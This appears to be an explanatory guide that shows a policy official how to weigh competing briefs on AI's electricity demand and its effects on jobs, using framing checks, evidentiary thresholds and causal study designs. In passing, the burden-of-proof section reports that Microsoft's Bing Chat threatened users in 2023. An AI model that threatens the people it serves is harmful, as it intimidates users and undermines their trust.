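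In 2025 the IEA wrote that data centres' electricity use would "more than double" by 2030, and in 2026 that it would roughly double. Its forecast for 2030 had barely changed, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours, but the baseline had moved from 2024, when data centres used 415 terawatt-hours, to 2025, when they used 485. Quoting the two phrases side by side could give the impression that the IEA had lowered its forecast.

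The IEA's 2025 scenarios for data centres' electricity use in 2035 run from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. A campaigner could accurately cite one of them to say that use may quadruple, and an operator could accurately cite another to say that growth may stop after 2030. The official should ask why the author's period ends when it does, and whether the author has quoted the central case.

Figures drawn from the same report can measure different outcomes. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, covers the same November outlook that others summarised as a doubling. Both can be right, because emissions rise more slowly than electricity use when the electricity gets cleaner. Figures can also cover different sets of data centres. In the IEA's 2026 projections, electricity use doubles for all data centres and triples for AI-focused ones. The headline of Morales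 (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, applies the doubling to AI data centres and adds that the extra strain amounts to "an entire Great Britain". That comparison seems to come from another part of the outlook. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly the UK's peak demand. The British comparison is therefore about peak power at a particular set of planned sites, while the doubling is a change in yearly consumption.

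An author may also measure one outcome and write about another. For example, a rise in electricity use does not by itself show that household bills will rise. The IEA expects prices to rise where supply is tight and new demand requires investment, but says they can fall where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs.

An accurate world average can be badly wrong for the place where an official works. American data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in 2024, and the IEA expects that to pass 1,200 by 2030. In Africa the figure was under 1 and is expected to be slightly under 2 by 2030. Data centres account for around 5% of expected electricity demand growth in emerging and developing economies and more than 20% in advanced ones.

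The official can put the same questions to her two briefs on jobs.

| Choice | Question | In a brief on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Number or share | A share of what? | Losses as a share of junior programmers, or of everyone in work |
| Gross or net | What is missing from the other side of the sum? | A figure such as 100 million jobs lost, with or without the jobs created |
| Baseline | Compared with which year, or which forecast? | Hiring compared with a boom year, or with an ordinary one |
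| Time span | Why does the period end there? | Five years, or ten |
| Which outcome | Would another measure move the same way? | Layoffs, vacancies, hours or pay |
| Whose outcome | Who is in the average? | Graduates, workers over fifty, or everybody |

### Restating a claim in the rival's frame

The official can test whether a framing choice matters by rewriting the claim as the opposing side would put it and keeping the recommendation unchanged. Suppose a campaigner writes, "Data centres' electricity use will nearly double by 2030, so the government should stop approving them." The operators' version would be, "Data centres will go from 1.7% to 2.8% of the world's electricity, so the government should stop approving them." The recommendation no longer follows, though the campaigner may still have a case on other grounds, such as a local grid that cannot take the load.

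Suppose an operator writes, "Data centres will use less than 3% of the world's electricity, so they need not pay extra towards the grid." An American official reading the same argument in the campaigner's frame would see, "Data centres will account for half of the growth in our demand, so they need not pay extra towards the grid." The conclusion does not follow from either figure. The question for the official is who should pay for new power lines and power stations where data centres need them. Neither brief has addressed it, and the IEA says that policymakers ultimately decide how to allocate such costs.

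To restate a numerical claim, a reader needs the quantity, the total it belongs to, the place and the dates. If the brief leaves one out, she can look it up or ask the author. If the recommendation follows from both the original claim and her restatement, the framing made no difference and she can move on. If it follows from only one, she should ask which version fits her decision. Sometimes the author's version does, and then the author has done nothing wrong.

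This check is worth doing on paper, because how a brief is presented affects whether politicians pay attention to it. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), a field experiment with more than 7,000 US state legislators. Working with an AI policy think tank, they sent legislators emails about AI that told a story, gave expert information, or only described the think tank. Stories and expert information drew about equal engagement, such as clicks on links, and both drew more than the plain description. Clicking a link is very different from voting for a policy, and the experiment does not show that stories mislead anyone. But legislators' interest in a brief is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains.

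### Who has to prove what

Authors often don't say which side has to prove its case, or how strong the proof must be. After reading the same studies, one author might write that a minister should wait because nobody has shown that AI causes serious harm, while another might write that the minister should act because nobody has shown that AI is safe.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours delay. They think the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study, and a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had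 flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess who said what.

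Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including government registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

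One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Supporters of that position have since argued more fully that acting early can produce useless or unnecessary rules, and that the relevant question is how much danger AI adds, for example in the case of chatbots and biological weapons. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies abused appeals to evidence. In the meantime, they want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

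So the two sides nearly agree about gathering evidence, and an official who reads only the titles would overestimate how much they disagree. They still differ over details. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply once a developer spends more than a set amount of money or computing power on a model, while the other side warns against relying too heavily on such crude measures of danger.

The argument that high standards favour delay is convincing where companies hold the evidence, because waiting will not make them publish it. The historical argument is weaker because tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change are all cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. To learn how often a call for more proof is a mistake, a reader would also need the warnings that turned out to be wrong, and Casper and colleagues don't count those. The similar wording also proves little.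 The doctor's advice was bad because the evidence against smoking was already strong in 1965, and the same sentence would be good advice about a danger for which the evidence was thin.

Casper and colleagues also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating its cost. Some of their fifteen measures do more than collect information. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could change who wins a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about creeping regulation by arguing that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is a fair answer about legislation, but it doesn't address the possible effect on lawsuits.

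The other side's weak point is the phrase "a high evidentiary standard". Unless it specifies how high, an opponent of any rule can always say that the evidence falls short. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The fuller statement of the case does name its authors' company ties.

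*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an advocacy brief, repeats much of the case that Casper and colleagues make and ends with the same quotation from a former tobacco-company scientist, so the two count as one argument. Hiscott grants that the tobacco comparison has limits, since some leaders of AI companies stress the dangers themselves. She then suggests, as a cynical interpretation, that they do so to gain control over their own oversight. If self-interest explains both playing risks down and playing them up, readers can't judge the risk from a company's statements and have to look at the evidence behind them.

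### How much evidence is enough

Neither side gives a number, but a simple rule from decision theory does. The government should act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by the loss gives the threshold:

threshold probability = cost of acting ÷ avoidable loss

Suppose two briefs discuss restricting some use of AI, and the restriction would cost 2 billion. Both authors accept the same studies and put the probability of harm at 5%, but they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

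| | Alarmed brief | Reassuring brief |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restriction | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Avoidable loss | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Threshold (cost ÷ loss) | 2% | 20% |
| Expected loss avoided at 5% | 5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Decision | Act | Wait |

The two authors reach different conclusions from the same evidence about the probability. Further research on the probability would settle their dispute only if it moved the estimate below 2% or above 20%. The official would do better to ask each author where the figure for the loss comes from.

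The threshold depends on the avoidable loss. If the harm would cost 100 billion but the restriction would prevent only a tenth of it, the avoidable loss is 10 billion and the threshold is 20%. An author who describes a catastrophe at length without addressing how well the proposed rule would work has left out half of the calculation. A reassuring brief can contain the matching mistake if it counts the cost of the rule in its most expensive form.

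The same arithmetic can be used to value monitoring. If monitoring could reveal in time whether the harm was coming, the government would pay for the restriction only if it was needed. At a probability of 5%, the expected cost of the restriction would fall to 0.1 billion (5% of 2 billion). On the reassuring brief's figures, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 billion, so the monitoring is worth up to 0.4 billion. On the alarmed brief's figures, the best choice without monitoring is to restrict now for 2 billion, so the monitoring is worth up to 1.9 billion. Both authors should therefore support a monitoring rule that costs 0.1 billion, even though they disagree about the restriction.

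This supports the distinction Casper and colleagues draw, within limits. Those values are maximums, because real monitoring misses things and raises false alarms. If the harm would arrive before the government could respond, monitoring is worth nothing, and on the alarmed brief's figures the official should recommend the restriction immediately.

The rule also counts every billion equally, whoever loses it. A government may reasonably pay more than the calculation would justify to avoid a loss it could never recover from, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim. The government should also be more careful about restrictions that would be hard to undo.

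The probability is usually the hardest number to get. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. This is a good reason to distrust a brief that gives such a probability to the nearest percentage point. But the minister still has to decide. If she waits because the risk seems too small, she is treating the probability as below the threshold. The official can ask the easier question of whether the probability is plausibly above 2%, or above 20%. The certainty ratings used in systematic reviews can help her judge how far to trust an estimate, but not where the threshold lies, which depends on the cost and the loss.

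## Deciding which causal claims to accept

"AI will destroy jobs" combines four claims: AI can do a task, firms adopt it for that task, firms cut jobs or stop filling them because of it, and total employment falls because the people affected do not find other work. Researchers have plenty of evidence that AI can do tasks, but much less for the other three claims. Briefs often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported all four.

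### From tasks to jobs lost

A campaigner might read that AI could do much of the work in 60% of jobs and write, "AI threatens 60% of jobs." The official can see how much this leaves out by putting invented figures on the steps between the finding and the claim.

| Step | Invented figure | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do much of the work | 60% of jobs | 60% |
| The employer has adopted AI for that work | 30% of those | 18% |
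| The employer has cut posts because of it | 25% of those | 4.5% |

The result (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 4.5%) is about a thirteenth of the headline figure. It still overstates the share of jobs lost, because it includes every job of this kind at the employers that made cuts, including the jobs they kept. If those employers cut one such job in five, 0.9% of jobs were lost. Total employment would fall by less than that if the people affected found other work, or if firms with lower costs sold more and hired more.

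The adoption figure has to describe the exposed jobs, not the average firm. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study of eleven highly exposed occupations, found that most employers had already taken some initiative on chatbots. Changing the second row from 30% to 60% doubles the result to 9%. Adoption also changes fast, so a result that is small today may not stay small.

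The reassuring brief can make the opposite mistake and conclude that no firm has cut jobs because of AI, since total employment is holding up. Total employment would also hold up if the workers who lost their jobs had found others, or if the cuts fell on a small group.

### How researchers score task exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published the scores that the best-known American study uses. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

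Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks. A model alone would halve the time on three, a model with extra software would halve it on another four, and neither would help much with the remaining three. Tasks in the second group count half, so the score is (3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5. This does not mean that AI could do half of the job, because the score ignores how many hours each task takes. It also does not mean that half of all bookkeepers will lose their jobs, since one who works twice as fast might take on twice as many clients.

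del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, compared many such scores. They found that the scores broadly agree that better-paid jobs are more exposed, but that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. They also object that the scores measure whether automating a task is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast it is. Their summary puts 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries at high exposure. A campaigner can get from there to a figure like 60% without inventing anything, by counting jobs with moderate exposure too. The official should therefore ask what cut-off an author used.

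Some newer measures use records of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by task, and separates those in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it assists. This comes closer to measuring adoption, but it covers only one company's customers, who may not be typical.

Exposure scores are still useful for ranking occupations so that researchers can compare the more exposed with the less exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says that much of the recent research uses this method and that the research is inconclusive so far.

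### What each kind of study can show

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or workplace experiment | AI made these people faster or better at this task | Whether their employer then cut posts |
| Survey of workers or firms | Who reports using AI, how often and for what | What would have happened without it |
| More and less exposed occupations, before and after | Whether exposed jobs did worse once AI arrived | Whether AI or something else about those jobs was the reason |
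| National registers linked to data on adoption | Whether adopters did differently from similar non-adopters | Effects that reach non-adopters too |
| Company layoff statements | What firms say in public | Their real reasons, and the people they never hired |
| Forecast | What follows if the author's assumptions hold | Whether they hold |

Experiments give the firmest evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks, because researchers assign the tool at random. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains at about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains may be smaller in messier work. An author who infers a 30% cut in staff from a 30% gain assumes that employers want the same amount of work done by fewer people. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent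 the time they saved on other tasks in the same job.

The reason an employer gives for layoffs may not be the real one. A firm with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, and a firm that has replaced people with AI may prefer not to mention it. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be far above or far below the number of layoffs AI caused, and it omits people whom firms would have hired without AI.

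A forecast depends on the steps that are hardest to observe. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to move to new jobs over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. Those two inputs are the second and third rows of the table above, so citing the forecast as evidence for them would be circular. The report also says that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so both of the official's briefs could quote it.

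### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

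Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that employment in both sets of occupations would have changed at the same rate without AI.

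Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, and the two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing 21 points of growth amount to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Briefs that quote only the 19% or only the stable total are drawing on the same payroll data.

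The headline shortfall was 13% in the first version and 16% in the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year. Treating 13%, 16% and 19% as one series makes the growth look faster than it was.

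Other people's summaries have also changed what the 13% refers to. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that American companies adopting AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. The percentage and age group match the first version of the Stanford paper, which compared occupations and did not observe which companies had adopted AI. The sentence seems to merge that paper with another one about adopting firms. These are careful academics with no obvious stake in the answer, but they still treated exposure as adoption, which is the mistake the official is looking for.

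Interest rates are the most common rival explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changes the estimated gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI, which is 17.8 points with the control and 17.9 without it. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which is harder to attribute to rates.

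Education is a stronger rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ mostly graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed group has a graduate share above 35%. Anything that hurt young graduates specifically, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate falls from 18 points to 9. They answer that AI may act through education, since it is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of the real effect. They also find a gap in occupations that employ few graduates. Both readings are reasonable, and the payroll data alone are not enough to choose between them.

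The paper's best positive evidence that AI is involved is that the employment declines appear mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people use it mainly for assistance, employment is flat or rising. Interest rates and poor schooling don't obviously explain that pattern.

The size of the gap depends on the starting date and the dataset. The most exposed group has lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers respond that government administrative records show a consistent pattern.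 They call their own findings descriptive facts and not causal estimates, so citing the paper for "AI has cut jobs for young people by 19%" overstates its findings.

### Do the firms that adopt AI cut jobs?

To fill the gap in the American evidence, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in eleven occupations and link their answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. The latest round has 25,000 respondents in 7,000 workplaces. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

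They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Briefs that give the limit as 1% are relying on an older version. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired, lost and dismissed people, including those early in their careers, at similar rates to other workplaces.

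This is the most direct test so far of whether adoption leads firms to cut posts, and it counts against attributing the exposure gap to firms that adopted AI. The strongest objection is that many workers in the comparison group also used AI. Even in workplaces with no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% had used a chatbot at work. And if every employer had slowed hiring because of AI, including those that only expected to use it, comparing employers would not reveal the slowdown. Humlum and Vestergaard answer that they find no effect even among people who use chatbots every day, or in firms that combine encouragement with their own chatbots and training, where 93% of workers had used one. That is a good answer to the concern that AI use in the comparison group hid an effect, but it does not rule out a slowdown that affected all firms alike.

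Their records also stop in December 2024, and much more capable models have come out since. The researchers expect effects on pay and hours to show up later, after firms have reorganised work.

American studies of adopting firms have pointed the other way. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a fall in junior employment similar to the one in the payroll data. They identify adopters by the AI skills firms ask for in job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture who uses a chatbot. An official who wants to know why the countries differ should start by comparing how each team decided that a firm had adopted AI.

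### Evidence on the whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the labour market as a whole. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. In 2025 they found broad stability instead. The lab's latest analysis, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

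The obvious rival explanation for a finding like this is that the effect exists but is too small or too narrow to see in aggregate data. On the Stanford figures, a 19% shortfall among exposed young workers would change total employment by about 1%, which other changes could easily mask. The lab plans to update its analysis regularly, which should catch a slow change that spreads, but a loss confined to one age group could go undetected for years.

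The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US reached a gloomier conclusion in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its recent average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

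The counterfactual here extends a past trend, with no comparison group, so the estimated shortfall depends on the slope of that trend. If white-collar growth would have slowed by just 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected level would be about 32.9 million instead of 33.4 million, and the shortfall would fall from 1.5 million to about 1 million. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring surge as other possible causes, and don't claim to have separated their effects from AI's. The figures on job advertisements are better evidence that AI played a role, because they at least compare industries.

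RAISE US also has an interest in the answer, although it is hard to say in which direction. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that the group has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group's purpose depends on AI actually disrupting work, but some of its partners would be blamed for that disruption.

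Two September 2026 studies of American graduates show how much the choice of outcome matters. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

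The two studies need not contradict each other. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers average earnings without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, not only those with exposed degrees. Neither "graduates are fine" nor "graduates are in trouble" summarizes the two studies well.

### How much an analyst's choices can matter

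Some of the disagreement comes from the analysts themselves. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses the Anthropic index, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do for part of their work. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an effect on employment but little on basic pay. Edlich and Slok call their evidence causal, but they found the biggest falls among the lowest earners. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so one might expect their wage growth to slow after 2023 even without AI.

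Those two teams used different data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams (161 researchers) the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter of the results showed a significant reduction in support, 17% showed a significant increase, and 58% showed neither. Some teams concluded the hypothesis was right, more concluded it was wrong, and a few thought the data could not test it.

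This could happen without any team being dishonest, because each had to decide which countries and years to include, how to measure immigration, and which other factors to control for. Breznau and colleagues recorded the decisions they could identify, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Researchers' expertise and prior beliefs hardly predicted their results.

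In a 2024 follow-up, the economist George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed the same experiment, grouping the teams by their members' views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate a more positive effect of immigration on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it a more negative one. The difference arose largely from how the teams designed their models. This is compatible with the first result, because opinions can shift the average estimate while most of the variation has other sources. An author's politics therefore gives an official a reason to examine the model, but two neutral authors can also reach very different estimates.

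Immigration and public opinion may be an extreme case, because the data covered a few dozen countries at most, which leaves a lot of room for choice in the analysis. A payroll file with millions of workers leaves less room, but still some. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 under six sets of controls in each of two samples of firms. All twelve estimates are negative. The eight that don't control for education show gaps of 15 to 19 points. The four that do show gaps of 5 to 9 points, and three of those are not statistically significant even by a loose standard.

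Printing all twelve lets a reader see what depends on the choice of model. The official should look for a table like this in any study that a brief relies on heavily. If the brief quotes 19 or 5 and the study reports a range, she should write the range in her claim table. If the study reports one model and no alternatives, she should treat the number as less certain than its margin of error suggests, because that margin covers only chance in sampling, not the choice of model.

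### A strict rule and a lenient rule

Authors also need a rule, usually unstated, for when to accept that one thing caused another. Suppose two authors read the same four studies. One accepts a causal claim only if the researchers observed who adopted AI and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. The other accepts it if the change came after AI arrived and was larger in the jobs that AI can do.

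| Study | Under the strict rule | Under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, young workers | Fails, as it has no data on which firms adopted | Passes: a 19% shortfall |
| Denmark | Passes: no effect on pay, hours or hiring | Young people's jobs declined there too |
| Burning Glass Institute | Fails, as it compares a trend with itself | Passes: entry-level advertisements fell where AI use is widespread |
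| Yale Budget Lab | Fails, as it did not compare adopters with non-adopters | Passes, but as evidence against an effect |

The strict author writes, "The only rigorous study finds that AI has had no effect on jobs." The lenient author writes, "Evidence from payrolls, Danish registers and job advertisements shows that AI is already taking young people's first jobs." All the studies are real, neither author misquotes a number, and both cite the same Danish paper.

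The official can test each author by applying the rule to the studies that the author would rather not use. The lenient author has to report the Yale analysis and Fairlie and Wu's paper, because a rule that accepts correlations must also accept studies that fail to find one. The strict author can't cite the Yale analysis as support, since "AI has had no effect" is also a causal claim and needs evidence of the same quality. That leaves one study of eleven occupations in one small country, up to the end of 2024. This is too little evidence to conclude that there is no effect, so a fair summary would be that we do not know yet.

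Which rule is better depends on the decision. A cheap measure, such as collecting better data on hiring, can be worth taking even if the causal claim behind it is fairly unlikely to be true, so the lenient reading can be enough to justify it. A measure that costs billions requires stronger evidence.

The official's minister is deciding about wage insurance, and for that decision the details of the causal story matter more than the choice of rule. Wage insurance pays only people who have lost a job, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers opened through reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at both ends of the exposure scale, and it fell at least as much at the exposed end. The Burning Glass researchers also wrote that the missing workers had never been hired. Someone who was never hired has no previous wage to insure. So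 even if the alarmed brief is right about what AI has done so far, its evidence on entry-level hiring supports a different remedy, such as help with first jobs. To support wage insurance, the brief's author would need evidence of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a little, mentioning suggestive findings of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, and the official could reasonably ask the author to start there.

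## Three briefs on AI and jobs, checked step by step

This section applies the checks to three American briefs on AI and jobs, written within about a year of each other. The most alarming is *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), who work for its senior minority member, Bernie Sanders. Rinehart (2025) replied three days later in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality, reviewed 28 widely cited studies in *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) and also presents its findings on a website, *AI & Jobs*.

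The Senate staff and TechEquity both distrust technology companies, but they disagree about what AI is doing to jobs.

### The Senate staff's 97 million jobs

| Claim | Type | Source cited | What the source found | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years | Forecast | The staff's own exercise with ChatGPT | A chatbot's ratings of 15,638 tasks | No. The step from tasks to jobs has no evidence behind it |
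| AI could cost 300 million jobs worldwide | Forecast | An article from Goldman Sachs | The equivalent of 300 million jobs is exposed to automation | No |
| Automation has lowered some workers' pay | Causal | A 2022 paper by two economists | It accounts for 50 to 70% of changes in the US wage structure over four decades | Yes, for earlier machines |
| Some corporations are already replacing workers with AI | Causal | Company statements and layoff counts | The same firms praised AI and cut jobs | Only weakly |
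| Congress should tax robots and shorten the working week | Recommendation | Various | Nothing to check | Evidence can inform this but cannot settle it |

The staff describe how they got the headline figure in two paragraphs, which is enough to reconstruct most of it.

1. They took the O*NET list of 867 occupations and kept the 774 that had detailed tasks.
2. They asked OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to rate each task. The options were that AI technology could not automate it within ten years, could automate it with a human involved, could partially automate it, or could fully automate it. AI technology here included automated machines as well as language models.
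3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which came to 97 million.

The fourth step largely determines the answer, and the staff do not state the rule they used. In an invented occupation, six core tasks count double and four supplemental tasks count once, for a total weight of 16. Of that weight, GPT-4.1 rates 3 as fully automatable, 5 as partially automatable, 5 as automatable with a human involved, and 3 as not automatable.

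| Possible rule | Share of employees displaced |
|---|---|
| Count only full automation | 3 ÷ 16 = 19% |
| Count partial automation as two thirds and automation with a human as one third | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| Count every kind of automation in full | 13 ÷ 16 = 81% |

The same ratings can therefore produce a forecast four times as large, depending on a choice that readers can't see. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, thinks the staff assumed that if machines could do 60 to 70% of a job's tasks, 60 to 70% of the workers would go, though he admits he might be wrong because the method is unclear. Any rule of this kind wrongly equates task exposure with job losses. Pethokoukis also asked ChatGPT whether the report's method was sound and published its harsh answer, which is no better evidence than ChatGPT's forecast.

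The published table of the twenty occupations with the largest losses also seems to contain a double count. It shows home health aides losing 1,574,601 jobs, or 40%, and personal care aides losing 973,098, or 25%. Those figures imply 3.94 million and 3.89 million workers, respectively. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the two occupations as a single group of roughly 4 million, so the staff appear to have applied the whole group's total to each. If so, the table overstates the losses by about a million or more. The error is small relative to the total of 97 million, but the O*NET list and the employment data may fail to match elsewhere too. The twenty occupations account for only 32.3 million of the losses, and the other two thirds come from occupations outside the table.

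The ranking is also odd for a method that the staff say builds on research into language models. That research finds that better-paid jobs are more exposed, but fast-food workers, freight movers and shop assistants are near the top of the staff's list, probably because the staff asked about machines too. Much of the forecast therefore depends on GPT-4.1's estimates of what robots will be able to do by 2035. Models have become much more capable since the staff ran their exercise, so some of these ratings may prove too cautious, but even with better ratings the forecast would still lack a step linking tasks to jobs.

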